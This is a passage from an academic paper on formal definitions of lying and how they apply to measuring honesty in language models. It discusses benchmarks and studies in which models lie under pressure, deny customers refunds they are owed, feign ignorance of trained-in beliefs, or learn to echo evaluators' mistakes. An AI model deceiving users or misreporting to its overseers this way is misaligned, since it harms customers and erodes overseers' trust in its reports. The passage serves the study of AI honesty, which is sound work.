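Caminada's definition is unusual in requiring the liar to know that the statement is false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the traditional definition requires the speaker to tell another person something the speaker believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. The speaker's belief can be mistaken. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the comrade is somewhere else, but the comrade happens to be there. The prisoner lied under the traditional definition, but he did not lie under the formula in our table, because his statement was true.

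Marsili, in *Lying*, argues against the knowledge requirement with a similar case. Bucocchio owes a friend 15 liras and has put 20 in a hidden pocket. When the friend asks for the money, Bucocchio says he doesn't have 15 liras on him, unaware that some of the money has fallen out through a hole in the pocket. His twin Pinocchio says the same thing in the same circumstances, except that his pocket is intact. Marsili thinks both lied, although only Pinocchio knew that his statement was false.

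In an interpreted system, we may not even be able to say that Pinocchio lied. If the two cases are runs in which the speaker has the same local state, and in one of them so much money has gone that the statement is true, then the speaker does not know in either run that it is false, so neither statement is a lie. An analyst who adds rare accidents to the set of runs can therefore clear every speaker whose local state is compatible with one.

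Belief and knowledge also lead to different verdicts about a language model in *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026). They trained it to assume that every user is female and to deny this when asked. When a user asks it to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, it uses feminine forms. When a user asks directly, it replies that it has no information about the user's gender. If our runs include men and women who send the same prompts, the model does not know the user's gender, so our formula counts its reply as an honest "I don't know", even though, judged by its belief, the model is feigning ignorance.

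van Ditmarsch (2011), in *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, builds a logic of lying on belief for this kind of reason: lies produce false beliefs, and knowledge cannot be false. He distinguishes three cases. Speakers who say p are truthful if they believe p, lying if they believe not-p, and bluffing if they believe neither. A truthful statement can be an honest mistake, when the speaker sincerely believes something false. Our table has no such category. Its "honest mistakes" include sincere errors, guesses, and statements that the speaker thinks are probably false.

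Some philosophers would count bluffing as lying too. Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, argues that every reasonable definition of lying requires the speaker either to believe that the statement is false or not to believe that it is true. If we adopted the corresponding formula for knowledge, S p ∧ ¬K p, lying would mean saying p without knowing it. Accusations of lying would survive coarsening, but refinement could overturn them. The asymmetry between accusation and acquittal therefore depends on which kind of lie we mean.

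### Belief-based definitions and intent

Accusations that rest on belief do not have the protection of the persistence theorem. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define an honest answer as the agent's best guess. For a question about a variable Y, the answer y is honest if

> Pr(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | what the agent observes)

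for every possible value y′. The probabilities are the agent's own, so an honest answer may be false. If we assume that they match the shares of prompts in each cell, we can apply the definition to the invoices. A's large cell contains two paid invoices and four unpaid ones, so "paid" is dishonest at all six prompts, including the two where it is true. Now split the cell into {3,4,5,6} and {7,8}. Half the invoices in the first part are paid, so "paid" ties for the best guess and is honest at all four prompts. The refinement has overturned four findings of dishonesty.

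Partitions also contain no information about intent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a witness who gives false testimony out of fear of the defendant, without meaning anyone to believe it. Some philosophers call this a lie, while others say lying requires an intention to deceive. An actor who says something false on stage has usually not lied on either view, yet the formula S p ∧ K¬p is true of the actor. The same problem arises when a language model plays a character.

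Definitions of AI deception differ in how much they require of the system. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) adapts a formal definition from the psychology of human deception, under which a language model deceives if it deliberately hides or invents facts to make someone believe, or keep believing, something the model itself thinks is false. This requires the model to have both an intention and a belief. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) takes its definition from the study of animal signalling and describes deception as inducing false beliefs to secure outcomes that benefit the system. Reclustering the system's activations cannot change whether the listener has a false belief.

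We need more operators to state the first kind of definition as a formula. Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014) add operators for belief, intention and communication to the logic, and use them to define lies, bullshit, half-truths and the withholding of information. Withholding information is not lying on the traditional definition, because the speaker makes no statement, but van Ditmarsch points out that silence can be a lie when everyone knows what it means. If the assistant always flags unpaid invoices and the user knows this, saying nothing about invoice 5 amounts to saying that it is paid.

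### Comparing statements with beliefs elicited elsewhere

An evaluator can test honesty without clustering activations by asking about the same fact in a second setting where the model has no reason to lie. The output partition then groups states by the model's answers in both settings. If our assistant says "paid" to all eight customers but tells a neutral questioner that invoices 5 to 8 are unpaid, its pairs of answers separate the paid invoices from the unpaid ones.

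In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) use this method on 1,500 examples written to tempt language models into lying. Each example pairs a proposition whose answer is known, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, with a prompt that pressures the model to answer falsely. They also ask the model about the proposition three times without pressure, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. If not, the model has "no belief" and cannot lie about the proposition. A lie is a statement under pressure that contradicts the belief, whether or not the belief is true.

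Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Among the ten in their main table, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. These models are now old, but the results show why it is useful to separate honesty from accuracy. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automated verdicts on 86.4% of them. They tried to build intent into the situations but did not test for it, and they left out lies of omission.

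KnownLieBench, a more recent benchmark from *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), is closer to the invoice example. A language model acts as a customer-service agent for a company that would prefer not to pay what it owes. The benchmark has 112 cases in eight areas, such as airline refunds and security deposits. The customer is entitled to the remedy in 64 cases, and a refusal is correct in the other 48. Before the conversation, the model sees the policy and the customer's record and answers a neutral question about whether the customer is entitled. The deception rate covers only conversations about the 64 valid claims in which the model answered this question correctly. A judge model must quote a false claim from the conversation before it can record a lie.

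The eighteen models lied in about a quarter of these conversations on average when they had a business incentive but no instruction to lie. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2 never lied, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in 52% to 54% of conversations, depending on the simulated customer's initial trust. When the models were instructed to deny the entitlement, the average rose to about 69%. Some models changed far more than others. Gemini-2.5-Flash, for example, went from 9–16% to 86–88%. Customers' initial trust had little effect on how often the models lied, but trusting customers caught fewer of the lies.

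### What each way of eliciting belief takes for granted

These methods avoid the choice of a clustering, but they still have to assume something about which situations the model can tell apart.

| Method | Source of the belief | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | neutral questions | under pressure, the model can still draw the distinction it draws when asked neutrally |
| KnownLieBench | a neutral question about the same case | the model can still tell valid claims from invalid ones during the conversation |
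| *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* | five answers by the default assistant | the model can draw the same distinctions when it plays another character |
| Cooney and colleagues | the model's written reasoning | the reasoning reflects the distinctions that guide the answer |

The third row refers to a study of lie detectors for models that play characters who deny known facts. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's default belief as what it says consistently across five samples as an ordinary helpful assistant, and keeps only questions where that belief is correct. It defines a character's statement as a lie if it contradicts the default belief. But Cooney and colleagues warn that a model may sincerely adopt a false belief when it plays a role. Someone who defines the local state at the moment of speaking therefore cannot just assume that the character knows what the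 assistant knows.

The same problem affects neutral questions in general. The neutral question and the tempting prompt are different runs, and under the knowledge clause, knowing something in one run does not imply knowing it in another. Cooney and colleagues require a liar to hold the contrary belief in the context of the lie, whereas some earlier studies accepted a belief held in any context. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may say it by reflex.

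KnownLieBench reduces this gap by using the same policy and record in both settings. A small additional experiment with two models looked for internal evidence of the entitlement by measuring how strongly the network's activations favoured "yes" over "no". At the customer's question, the measurements were similar whether or not the instructions told the model to deny the claim, but by the time the model began to answer, they were lower under the deceptive instructions. This might mean the information had become less available, but a model about to write "no" could give a low reading while still distinguishing valid claims from invalid ones. The paper warns against treating the measurement as a direct measure of belief.

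A correct neutral answer also proves less than the knowledge clause requires. A model that always said "yes, the customer is entitled" would pass the check in all 64 valid cases without distinguishing them from the others. It would fail in the 48 cases where refusal is correct, so the results for both groups matter. Knowledge in the strict sense requires that the model's information in a valid case rule out every invalid one.

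For general facts, the knowledge clause is too easy to satisfy. The US poverty rate in 2020 is the same in every ordinary run of a language model, so even an untrained network counts as knowing it, and every false statement about it counts as a lie under every clustering. To represent ignorance of the poverty rate, we would need runs with a different rate and perhaps different training data. Ren and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring consistent answers, which an untrained network would be unlikely to give.

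One of their six types of example has no neutral questions. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that the prompt in these examples already supplies the relevant facts. Leaving out the questions means counting whatever the prompt states as something the model believes, much as using the full activation vector does. This is reasonable when a short prompt plainly states that an invoice is unpaid, but riskier when the fact is somewhere in a long document or the model has to calculate it.

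A model asked a neutral question may also answer with what the questioner would accept instead of what it believes. Friedl and colleagues describe a model that learns to judge computer code from a human engineer's verdicts. If all the verdicts during training are correct, a model that reports its own best guess and one that predicts the engineer's verdict behave identically in training, and differ only on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to find. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method is not biased toward any of several equally capable agents, and the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside training, the method may produce a model that predicts the evaluator's verdicts, even though all the feedback was correct. Asked neutrally about a subtle flaw, that model would repeat the engineer's mistake, and an evaluator would record a false statement as an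 honest one.

A model's reasoning is evidence from the same run as its statement. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something, and checked that each model's reasoning mentioned what its answers denied. Of the four lie detectors they tried, the three that did not read the reasoning had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 (chance is 0.5) on models that were merely following instructions to lie, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the 13 trained models. The detector that read the reasoning reached 0.82 on the trained models, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief. As they point out, anyone who verifies that a model believes the opposite of what it says has already detected the lie by some other means, so a test set of verified lies can contain only lies that some method can detect.
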